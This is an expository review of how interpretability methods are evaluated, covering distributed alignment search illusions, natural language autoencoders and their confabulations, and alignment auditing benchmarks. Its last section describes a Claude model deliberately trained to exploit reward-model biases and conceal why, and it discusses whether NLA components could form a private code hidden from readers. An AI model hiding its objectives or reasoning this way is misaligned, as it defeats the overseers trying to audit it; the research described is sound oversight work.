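Early studies looked for each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why that can fail. Their example network answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It rotates the two inputs by 20°, adds the resulting neurons, and answers "true" if the total exceeds 1.8. Swapping the first input from (1, 1) into (0, 1) should give "true", but swapping the first neuron gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". If researchers undo the rotation before the swap and restore it afterwards, the total is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

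Their method, *distributed alignment search*, learns the rotation. It rotates both activations, copies the first few coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, with the network frozen, until the output after a swap matches the algorithm's. The training objective is a smooth version of interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues report that accuracy as their main result, measured on the training data and from the best of three runs. Later studies such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) use held-out swaps, so overfitting to the training swaps can't inflate the score. They still evaluate the rotation by the same criterion it was trained on.

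Geiger and colleagues also tested a network that takes four objects and classifies whether the first pair and the second pair have the same relation, equal or unequal. At the network's first layer, a fitted rotation reached 100% accuracy in matching an algorithm that computes whether each pair is equal. The same procedure reached only about 50%, which is chance, for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, so the rotation was not flexible enough to fit every proposed algorithm.

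They also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The fitted match for a variable representing whether one word implies the other scored 100%, but this score did not distinguish storing that relation from storing the two words themselves. A second rotation split the fitted space almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, so the network seemed to have stored the words and not the relation between them.

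Finally, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to untrained networks that were at chance on the four-object task. It could not raise the score in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They take this as a check that the method cannot build new behaviour from random structure. For large networks, the result seems more like evidence that 50% is the wrong baseline.

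### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023) found that a fitted direction can pass the swap test even if the network does not normally use it. The test requires that the two inputs' activations differ along the direction and that moving along it changes the output. A search can find a direction in which one part meets the first condition and an unrelated part meets the second.

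Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden values:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × (second value) + (third value).

The first value is *disconnected*, because nothing reads it. The second is *dormant*, because it could change the output but is 0 on every input. The network uses the third to compute its output.

Now consider a swap along v = (1, 1)/√2, the diagonal of the plane formed by the first two values. If x is 3 for the base and 7 for the source, the activations in this plane are (3, 0) and (7, 0). They differ by 4/√2 along v, so the swap adds 4/√2 × v = (2, 2) to the base, which becomes (5, 2). The third value, which normally carries x, stays at 3, so the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, exactly as if v held x. Swapping either of the first two values alone leaves the output at 3.

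Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier circuit work had found unimportant. The MLP has 3,072 internal values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from the output. For comparison, they also fitted a direction in the *residual stream* (the running total of all components' outputs) just after that layer. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average.

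| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a disconnected part of the direction, which nothing reads, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect remains after either removing the disconnected part or swapping the whole activation. "Disconnected" is an approximation there, meaning the part that three attention heads important for the task do not read. The residual-stream direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads are most sensitive.

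Makelov and colleagues measured all these effects on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, but the new data alone did not expose the illusion. The comparisons in the table exposed it, and the search had not optimised for any of them.

#### The reply and the remaining dispute

Wu, Geiger and others published a reply in 2024. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reply as arguing that a direction a network really uses can overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so relying on ignored directions does not make a result an illusion. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), the reply also attributes the illusions to particular ways of evaluating and the chosen definition of causality.

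The point about overlap is sound, but overlap alone does not explain the results in GPT-2's MLP. Suppose a network writes x along the diagonal, giving activations such as (3, 3) and (7, 7), and later layers read only the second value. The diagonal is then partly disconnected but genuine. In that case, swapping the second value alone or the whole activation would work just as well as swapping along the diagonal, but neither did in GPT-2.

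Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another possible interpretation of their results, in which two directions both carry the variable but normally cancel out, and the swap disrupts the cancellation. They find this implausible because it would have to happen in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components. They also concede that the labels in their toy network are arbitrary, since rotating its hidden values can turn the diagonal into the working direction. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix values from different components.

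The disagreement is partly about what counts as representing a variable. The MLP direction qualifies if it is enough that swapping activations along it can control the output, but not if the claim is about how the network processes ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) similarly distinguishes harmless interventions, which move activations only in directions that don't affect the network's behavior, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that are normally inactive.

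### Maps flexible enough to match anything

A rotation is only one kind of map, and the formal definition of a match allows any map that can be reversed. Even with restricted maps, several algorithms can match the same network, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets these assumptions:

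- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in order, with room to spare.
- The network performs the task correctly.

They argue that these assumptions are reasonable and prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for a randomly initialised transformer. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

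The addition example shows how the proof works. The map does the addition itself, whatever method the network uses. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can recover (1, 2, 3), compute S = 3, and store S in a separate coordinate while keeping the input in the others. After the swap, the coordinates hold S = 9 and the input (1, 2, 3). The reversed map must turn this combination into an activation that makes the network answer 12, and the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

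The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps using reversible neural networks. On the four-object task, rotations worked much worse in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but the flexible maps were nearly perfect in every layer. The flexible maps also exceeded 80% on an untrained network. The algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% even with a flexible map, probably because the map was too small.

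The test on indirect object identification used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with one variable, the order in which the names recur. The flexible maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so they violate the theorem's fifth assumption and the theorem does not cover them.

### Tests that restore some weight

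A match is evidence for an algorithm only if the map would probably have failed if the algorithm were wrong. Restricting the map makes failure more likely because the map can do less of the computation itself. On the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training began. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's own performance.

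Sutter and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to favour linear maps, but say they cannot justify it formally. A linear map would miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes had higher accuracy than the model itself, so they too may have learned some of the task.

The labels may contribute to this, because they usually come from an algorithm that researchers wrote before studying the model. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) instead let the investigator specify which answers a variable can produce and which one a swap should yield. On science questions, their method tracked the model's own answers better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did.

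Testing a map on kinds of input it wasn't trained on can show whether it has memorised its training cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the test names was low. This check is limited, since the illusory direction in GPT-2 had passed a similar one.

Even a large number of ordinary inputs may also fail to distinguish the candidates. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) considers 64 candidate algorithms for networks that read handwritten digits. It proves that anyone who chooses among them using only ordinary inputs will, for some network, choose an algorithm that mispredicts at least 36% of interventions on one or two variables. Researchers need new kinds of intervention as well as new inputs.

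An average can also hide failures on some inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, then looks for clusters of linked inputs. This separates inputs that the algorithm explains well from those it does not, although the method still uses the original criterion.

Testing a map on a random network shows how well it can score when there is no learned algorithm to find. The same check is used for sparse autoencoders. In Geiger and colleagues' small networks, a rotation scores 100% on trained networks and about 50% on an untrained one, so the score depends largely on what the network learned. In the Pythia experiment, the flexible map scores 100% on both, so its score is no evidence that the network learned the algorithm.

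### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a linear map can already be too flexible. When the swap involves one coordinate, any linear map changes the activation as follows:

new activation = base + (r · (source − base)) × w.

The map reads the difference between the inputs along direction r and writes it along direction w. A rotation has to use the same direction for both, but other linear maps can use different ones as long as r · w = 1, so they can read one property and use it to control another. Sutter and colleagues prove that a map of this kind will match the network to a false algorithm if one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

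They demonstrated this with a rotation followed by a free linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they made the gender of a singular subject determine whether the verb was singular or plural, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The fitted map worked on held-out sentences, although a competent English model has no reason to contain such a rule.

Researchers had taken their second case seriously. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and the benchmark MIB proposes that it might store whether to carry a one. If so, copying this variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64, which has one, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the slightly freer map produced the predicted answers.

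Sutter and colleagues then tested properties that the map's training had not rewarded. Removing the two fitted dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests but does not prove that the model hardly relied on them for addition, since models can sometimes compensate for missing components. The direction that separated carry from no carry was also perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. When they fitted a genuine rule, that singular subjects take singular verbs, the corresponding directions aligned.

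The most telling check fitted rules that had to be false. The same kind of map was trained to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Llama does not add 3 when it carries, so the equally successful fit for 10 is very weak evidence that it carries a one in this way. The model may still store the carry in a non-linear form that these maps cannot reach.

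## Text explanations rewarded for rebuilding activations

Researchers can use a fitted map only to look for variables that someone has already proposed. An explanation in ordinary language can describe other variables too, and people can read it without further analysis. Language models already write the descriptions of SAE latents, and researchers have begun training models to write explanations that score higher.

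### Descriptions chosen by a simulator

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was an early step in this direction. It described all 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B. An *explainer* model generated several descriptions of each neuron from texts that activated it most. A *simulator* model then used each description to predict how active the neuron would be on every token of new texts. A description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. For one neuron, five descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and the highest-scoring one listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

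For each of 2,000 neurons, they kept the best of 50 descriptions and trained the explainer to write descriptions like these. They then drew 25 descriptions per neuron from the new explainer and again kept the best. These final descriptions averaged a score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people had written.

This comparison favours the explainer, because the simulator's score shaped the explainer's training and selected its output, while the people presumably wrote their descriptions without that score. If a style of description happens to suit this simulator, it will also suit it on new texts, and the final simulator had learned from descriptions that an earlier version picked. Still, a description can score well only if it helps predict what a real neuron does, so the score also depends on something outside the two models.

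### Training a natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes whole activations instead of single neurons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the method and applied it to Claude models. Let h be the activation at one layer and position, rescaled to length 1. A *verbalizer*, a copy of the model, receives h in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation z, usually four or five short paragraphs. A *reconstructor*, a second copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads z and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), the same quantity as an SAE's explained variance.

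The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer has to learn by reinforcement because gradients do not pass through the words it samples. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring explanations more likely.

This objective doesn't reward text for being true, or even readable. Two additions help keep it readable. The first is a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read many pieces of text and listed the features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer then learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations degenerated into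 garbled text while FVE kept rising. The second addition is a penalty on the KL divergence between the verbalizer's word probabilities and those it had before reinforcement learning, which discourages it from drifting from ordinary English. Reinforcement learning then raised FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

An NLA's fluency is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are correct. Readers may trust an NLA because it writes in the style of Claude's summaries, just as viewers trusted some saliency maps because they looked like outlines of the object.

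### Picking out an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that text only has to identify an activation to rebuild it, which is a weaker requirement than describing it correctly. They imagine an explanation which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, removing the second part, about what the activation does, would not lower the score. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. An intervention on the activation could distinguish these versions, because they predict different behaviour.

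An activation can be easy to identify from a description that gets the details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a closely related method that another researcher developed independently. Its explanations were specific enough to identify the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but they often kept the outline of a text and changed its contents. For example, Alice giving apples to Bob became Sarah giving away marbles.

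Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the distinction on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test used the NLA's reconstructor to rebuild an activation from each competing explanation, then chose the explanation whose reconstruction was closest to the real activation. It chose the right explanation over explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the right explanation in which another model had changed a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it chose the original 60.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%).

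The geometry shows why a small falsehood costs so little. The reconstruction typically misses the real activation by about 22°. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by only 1.6°, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. By Pythagoras, the new error is roughly

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06°,

an increase of 0.06°. That is also the average increase Denamganaï measured for explanations with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim raised the error by 1.78°, about 30 times as much.

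The 60.2% is harder to interpret because Denamganaï has to assume that the original explanation was true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the claims made by the released NLA for this model. Both versions of the altered claim were therefore probably false in many of Denamganaï's pairs. The geometric result is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on which version was true.

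The most direct way to identify an activation is to quote the text that produced it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They ran this test to check a variant NLA that reads activations from 12 positions, often quotes the text word for word, and reached about 0.8. Both figures are for Qwen3-8B, so they do not transfer directly to Claude. Quoted words don't describe what the model was doing with them, so 0.64 is still a useful null baseline, and it makes an FVE of 0.7 look much less impressive than a baseline of 0 would.

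### Checks outside the reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognised that the objective could reward the wrong thing, and ran several checks that were not part of it.

#### Looking for a private code

The verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, as L2X's selector and predictor did, so they could develop a code that people cannot read. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French or shuffled their paragraphs before giving them to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï found similar results on the Qwen NLA. The median paraphrase by an outside model moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to another activation's explanation, although about one in 20 moved it by more than 25%.

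This is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. It doesn't show whether the words are true, because a careful paraphrase or translation preserves false claims along with true ones. Condensing the explanation to two or three sentences did lower FVE substantially, and so did removing claims that contradicted each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably attribute these drops to missing information. But contradictory claims cannot all be true, so the second drop suggests that the reconstructor was getting useful information from some false claims.

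An explanation quoted by Lek and colleagues shows how this might work. The source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These names are all wrong and contradict one another, but together they indicate a person's name with a particular sort of ending. A reconstructor could use that information even though the names would mislead a reader.

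#### Comparing and deleting claims

The explanations also agreed well with the SAE latents that were active at the same position. An SAE cannot generate a plausible guess about the context as a language model can, so this comparison is somewhat independent. However, latents tend to represent broad concepts and the explanations are usually more specific, so agreement supports an explanation's theme more than its details.

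Next, the researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the reconstructor may instead respond to how close a claim comes to the right region of activation space, which would also make true claims matter most, related false claims less and unrelated ones least. The experiment tested only claims about the text, so it provides no evidence about claims such as "the model is planning a rhyme".

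#### Steering with an edited explanation

The most independent of these checks uses the model's own behaviour, which plays no part in the reward. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation:

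new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = (edited reconstruction) − (original reconstruction)

and α sets the strength. Here h is the original activation at its normal length. With enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". The procedure succeeded only about half the time, and simply replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

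A vector that promotes the word "mouse" might have worked whether or not the model had planned to write "rabbit". The researchers designed a second experiment to avoid this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. This edit did not simply insert the desired answer, but the resulting vector still made odd answers more common than a random vector did. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and it did not appear when they tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

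Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but they do not accept that the experiment confirms the NLA's explanation. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond much as it would to a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiments do show that the reconstructor can turn an edit to the English text into a direction the model responds to. Researchers could also test the original explanation by making the same edits to explanations that omit the plan or get it wrong, then checking whether those vectors steer the model less well.

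### False claims and useful information

*Confabulations* are claims in an explanation that the source text contradicts or does not support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many of them. Broad themes were right more often than names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA produced the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, though it might have been expected to fall if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones.

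Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and got a less reassuring result: confabulation tended to rise with FVE. A language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the source text. Another judge, which saw only the explanation, counted writing defects such as unfinished sentences and contradictions. Lek and colleagues averaged the two measures, each relative to its value after the warm start, to get a confabulation index. Over training, the index correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

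The explanations became more useful at the same time. Lek and colleagues measured this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge read only an explanation and had to answer who lent the book. They divided the probability the judge gave to the right answer after reading the matching explanation by the probability it gave after reading the explanation of the other text. This ratio was typically two to three after the warm start, and three to eleven within a few hundred training updates. It would have been one if the explanations had mentioned only that a book was lent.

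Four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models show the same combination. A judge given only their explanations picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time, yet the source texts contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in those explanations. Such an explanation can give a reader a good rough idea of what a text is about, but the reader can't trust any particular sentence enough to quote it.

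#### Starting from false summaries

Lek and colleagues also cite a study of how much the warm start matters, in which NLAs were trained on Qwen2.5-7B with different versions of Claude's summaries. In one version, Claude was told to make every statement false. After the warm start, this NLA's FVE was only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for an NLA with normal summaries. Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap, to 0.68 against 0.70, even though the share of plausible claims, meaning those true of the text, rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In the normal NLA, training reduced that share from 21% to 7.6%.

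Training did remove useless text. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the NLA learned to repeat the sentence, but it disappeared from the explanations within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, in which case the reward does not discourage it.

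A few accurate words about the last token, rather than the false statements, may account for most of the score. Even when Claude was supposed to write only false statements, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each normal summary reached an FVE of 0.67. This would be less worrying than a hidden code in the false statements, but it would also mean that FVE barely tests the rest of the explanation.

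#### Why the trends differ

The difference between the original study's flat rate and the later increases is partly due to measurement. The confabulation index gives equal weight to false claims and bad writing. Lek and colleagues' figures for late in training suggest that writing defects roughly doubled, while the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most about a sixth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily, so the two studies disagree less than the high correlations suggest. Such correlations are also easy to get within a single training run, because any two quantities that drift steadily will correlate, even if neither causes the other.

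The models also differ, with the flat rate coming from Claude models and the increases from models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Among the released NLAs, the smallest model had the highest share of unsupported or contradicted claims (92.6%) and the two largest had the lowest (about 76%). This hints that size matters, but four models are too few to establish it. The studies also used different judges and may have distinguished vague claims from false ones differently. The same judge would have to grade checkpoints from both kinds of model to settle which of these differences matters most. None of the studies found that better reconstruction made ordinary NLAs more truthful.

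### Auditing scores that peak early

Claims about the source text are easy to check, but people use NLAs to learn things the text does not show. Bazzani and Mossing built tests closer to that use and tracked the results during NLA training on Qwen3-8B. In one test, Qwen had to say which of three periods between 1700 and 1920 a passage of prose came from. It answered more accurately from the NLA's explanations than from the passage itself under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. In another, the NLA explained the activation from just before Qwen answered a mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning, and a judge checked whether the explanation contained a plausible method of solution.

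These tests are largely independent of FVE. One weakness is that the verbalizer, as a complete language model, might infer a date or a solution method while writing, even if the activation contained only clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the same possibility for their NLAs.

Bazzani and Mossing averaged the results over 12 runs, using three random seeds for each of four training recipes. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. Over the next 400, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the scores for historical period and mathematics fell. Scores for guessing an author's age and for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed about level. The NLA kept improving at revealing a secret word that researchers had trained a model to hide, and at naming a concept that they had injected into its activations.

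They suggest that where a score stays level, the activation may hold little more of the information that the score measures, and where it keeps rising, the NLA may still be learning to report information that raises its reward. Where a score fell, they suspect that the information was present but did not help reconstruction enough to be included. Explanations in these experiments were limited to 150 tokens, so words that help to rebuild the activation can crowd out words that would help an auditor. This resembles the case of Goodhart's law in which optimising a proxy first advances the real goal and then reverses some of the gain. A developer could stop training when the auditing scores peak, but those scores would then have been used to choose the NLA and would be a less independent measure of its quality.

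### Changing the reward

#### Rewarding a distribution of activations

Lek and colleagues identify a limitation of the reconstruction reward that would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. Suppose an explanation z is compatible with several activations, and let μ be their average. All activations have length 1, so for any estimate u of length 1 the expected squared error is 2 − 2(μ · u). The best estimate points in the direction of μ, which gives

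lowest expected error = 2 − 2‖μ‖.

The reward therefore depends only on the average of the compatible activations. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. With no explanation, the average is zero and the error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also average to zero. The error is still 2, so the verbalizer gets no credit for a true and informative statement.

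Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation,

x = ah + bε, with a² + b² = 1,

where ε is random noise. The reconstructor has to work out what the noise was. If the true activation points right and the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" settles the matter. The verbalizer's reward combines the reconstructor's accuracy across many noise levels. In this example, the explanation earns about ln 2, which is the value of halving the number of candidates.

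The table compares the standard reward with Flow-NLA. For the last column, a judge used only the explanation to answer questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense.

| Model and reward | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
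| Gemma-3-12B, standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer false or unsupported claims than standard training, and a reader could learn about as much from its explanations. The comparison is informative because neither reward includes the source text or the judges' opinions, so both defect columns are still held-out criteria. Most of Flow-NLA's claims still lacked support. It mainly prevented the deterioration that standard training causes after the warm start.

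It is also unclear why the new reward helped. The argument about averages shows that it can credit more kinds of information, but not that it gives true statements more credit than false ones. Lek and colleagues say that it may still reward unsupported wording, and that they cannot attribute the whole effect to the reward because of differences in how they ran the models.

#### Paying for true claims

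Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded accuracy directly. After 500 ordinary iterations, they trained an NLA for 50 more with the reward

−‖h − ĥ‖² + β(s − 5)/4,

where s is a score from 1 to 9 that Claude Opus 4.8 gave for the accuracy of an explanation's claims. The judge compared the explanation with the preceding text and with four continuations that Qwen had generated. They set β so that the judge's score accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and of the other scores only sensitivity to injected concepts clearly fell.

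An earlier attempt, in which Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, instead made the explanations vaguer. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The supervised one described an "academic event or presentation announcement", "likely university setting". It avoided the false names by being vague, although the judge's instructions in the later version explicitly gave almost no credit for empty statements. The drop in false claims would have looked like a success if Bazzani and Mossing had not measured vagueness separately.

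They shortened the supervised phase in response, and vagueness then rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on their scale. But the vagueness score had now influenced their choice of training recipe, so it too was a less independent check.

The accuracy score lost far more of its value as an independent check, because Opus 4.8 judged accuracy both in the reward and in the final evaluation. If Opus tends to accept a certain kind of mistake, training will favour explanations that contain it, and the evaluation will count them as accurate. In the terms of the worked example at the start, the judge's errors are now part of e, the error in the training score, and the final evaluation shares them. Testing on new texts would not reveal this. Human readers or a different judge would help, as long as nobody tuned the NLA to satisfy them.

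Even a perfect judge would leave uncheckable claims uncorrected. Bazzani and Mossing told theirs to ignore such claims when scoring, including claims about the model's inner state, which are often the ones an auditor cares about most. For an ordinary NLA, Šekrst and Geld propose treating the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for the uncheckable ones. That is a sensible precaution when both kinds of claim come from the same training. But once the reward corrects only the checkable claims, their error rate can fall while the uncheckable claims remain as unreliable as before.

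## Tests with planted answers and predictions of behaviour

Researchers cannot check an NLA's claims about a model's plans against the source text, but they have two main alternatives. They can plant a mechanism or an aim in a network, so that they know in advance what a correct explanation would contain. Or they can leave the network unchanged and test whether an explanation helps somebody predict its behaviour, which they can measure.

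### Networks that run a known program

Both Miller and colleagues and Shi and colleagues examined planted circuits made with Tracr, a compiler that turns programs written in RASP into transformer weights. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation that collects information from other positions becomes an attention head, and one that transforms a value in place becomes an MLP layer. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. Because the weights aren't trained, the person who wrote the program knows what each one is for.

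Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, no component has more than one function, and superposition doesn't arise unless researchers compress the network afterwards. A method that fails on such a network has a serious fault, but success is weak evidence that it will work on a language model.

InterpBench, which Geng and colleagues used, is designed to be more realistic. It starts from a known program and trains a transformer until swapping activations between two runs has the same effect on the output as swapping the corresponding variables in the program. It also trains the components outside the intended circuit to have no effect on the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network. However, distributed alignment search trains its rotations with these same swaps, called interchange interventions, so InterpBench is a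 less independent test of that method than of, say, an SAE.

### One hidden aim and several kinds of auditor

Nobody can write out a whole language model as a program, so researchers plant an aim in the model and ask auditors to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up an *auditing game* of this kind. The target model exploits flaws in reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters.

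Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this aim. Its training text included documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as a preference against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned about these biases and is exploiting them, not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in every recipe.

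*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective. People who have learned the answer cannot repeat the test, so tests with human auditors yield very few results. AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an agent that could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. One agent working alone succeeded 13% of the time. Running many in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%.

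Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and data search were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the SAE helped only when its training data included the documents about the Oxford study. With an SAE trained on other text, the agents failed. The SAE may therefore have worked just as a way to search for the incriminating documents. That would be less useful in a real audit, where the relevant documents might be very rare or the aim might not come from particular documents.

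#### Auditing without the planted documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text and gave them to a new agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply and ran the NLA on that reply. The NLA's explanations described the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the agent's success rates without access to training data. These rates appear below with those of the 2025 agents.

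| Auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2025 agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools | 13% |
| Many such agents combined | 42% |
| 2026 agent with an NLA, no training data | 12–15% |
| 2026 agent without an NLA, no training data | Under 3% |

The 2025 and 2026 figures are not comparable because the auditor model and its set-up changed. Comparing the last two rows gives some of the best evidence for NLAs. The reconstruction reward does not depend on winning an audit, and the agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time even when they had other interpretability tools.

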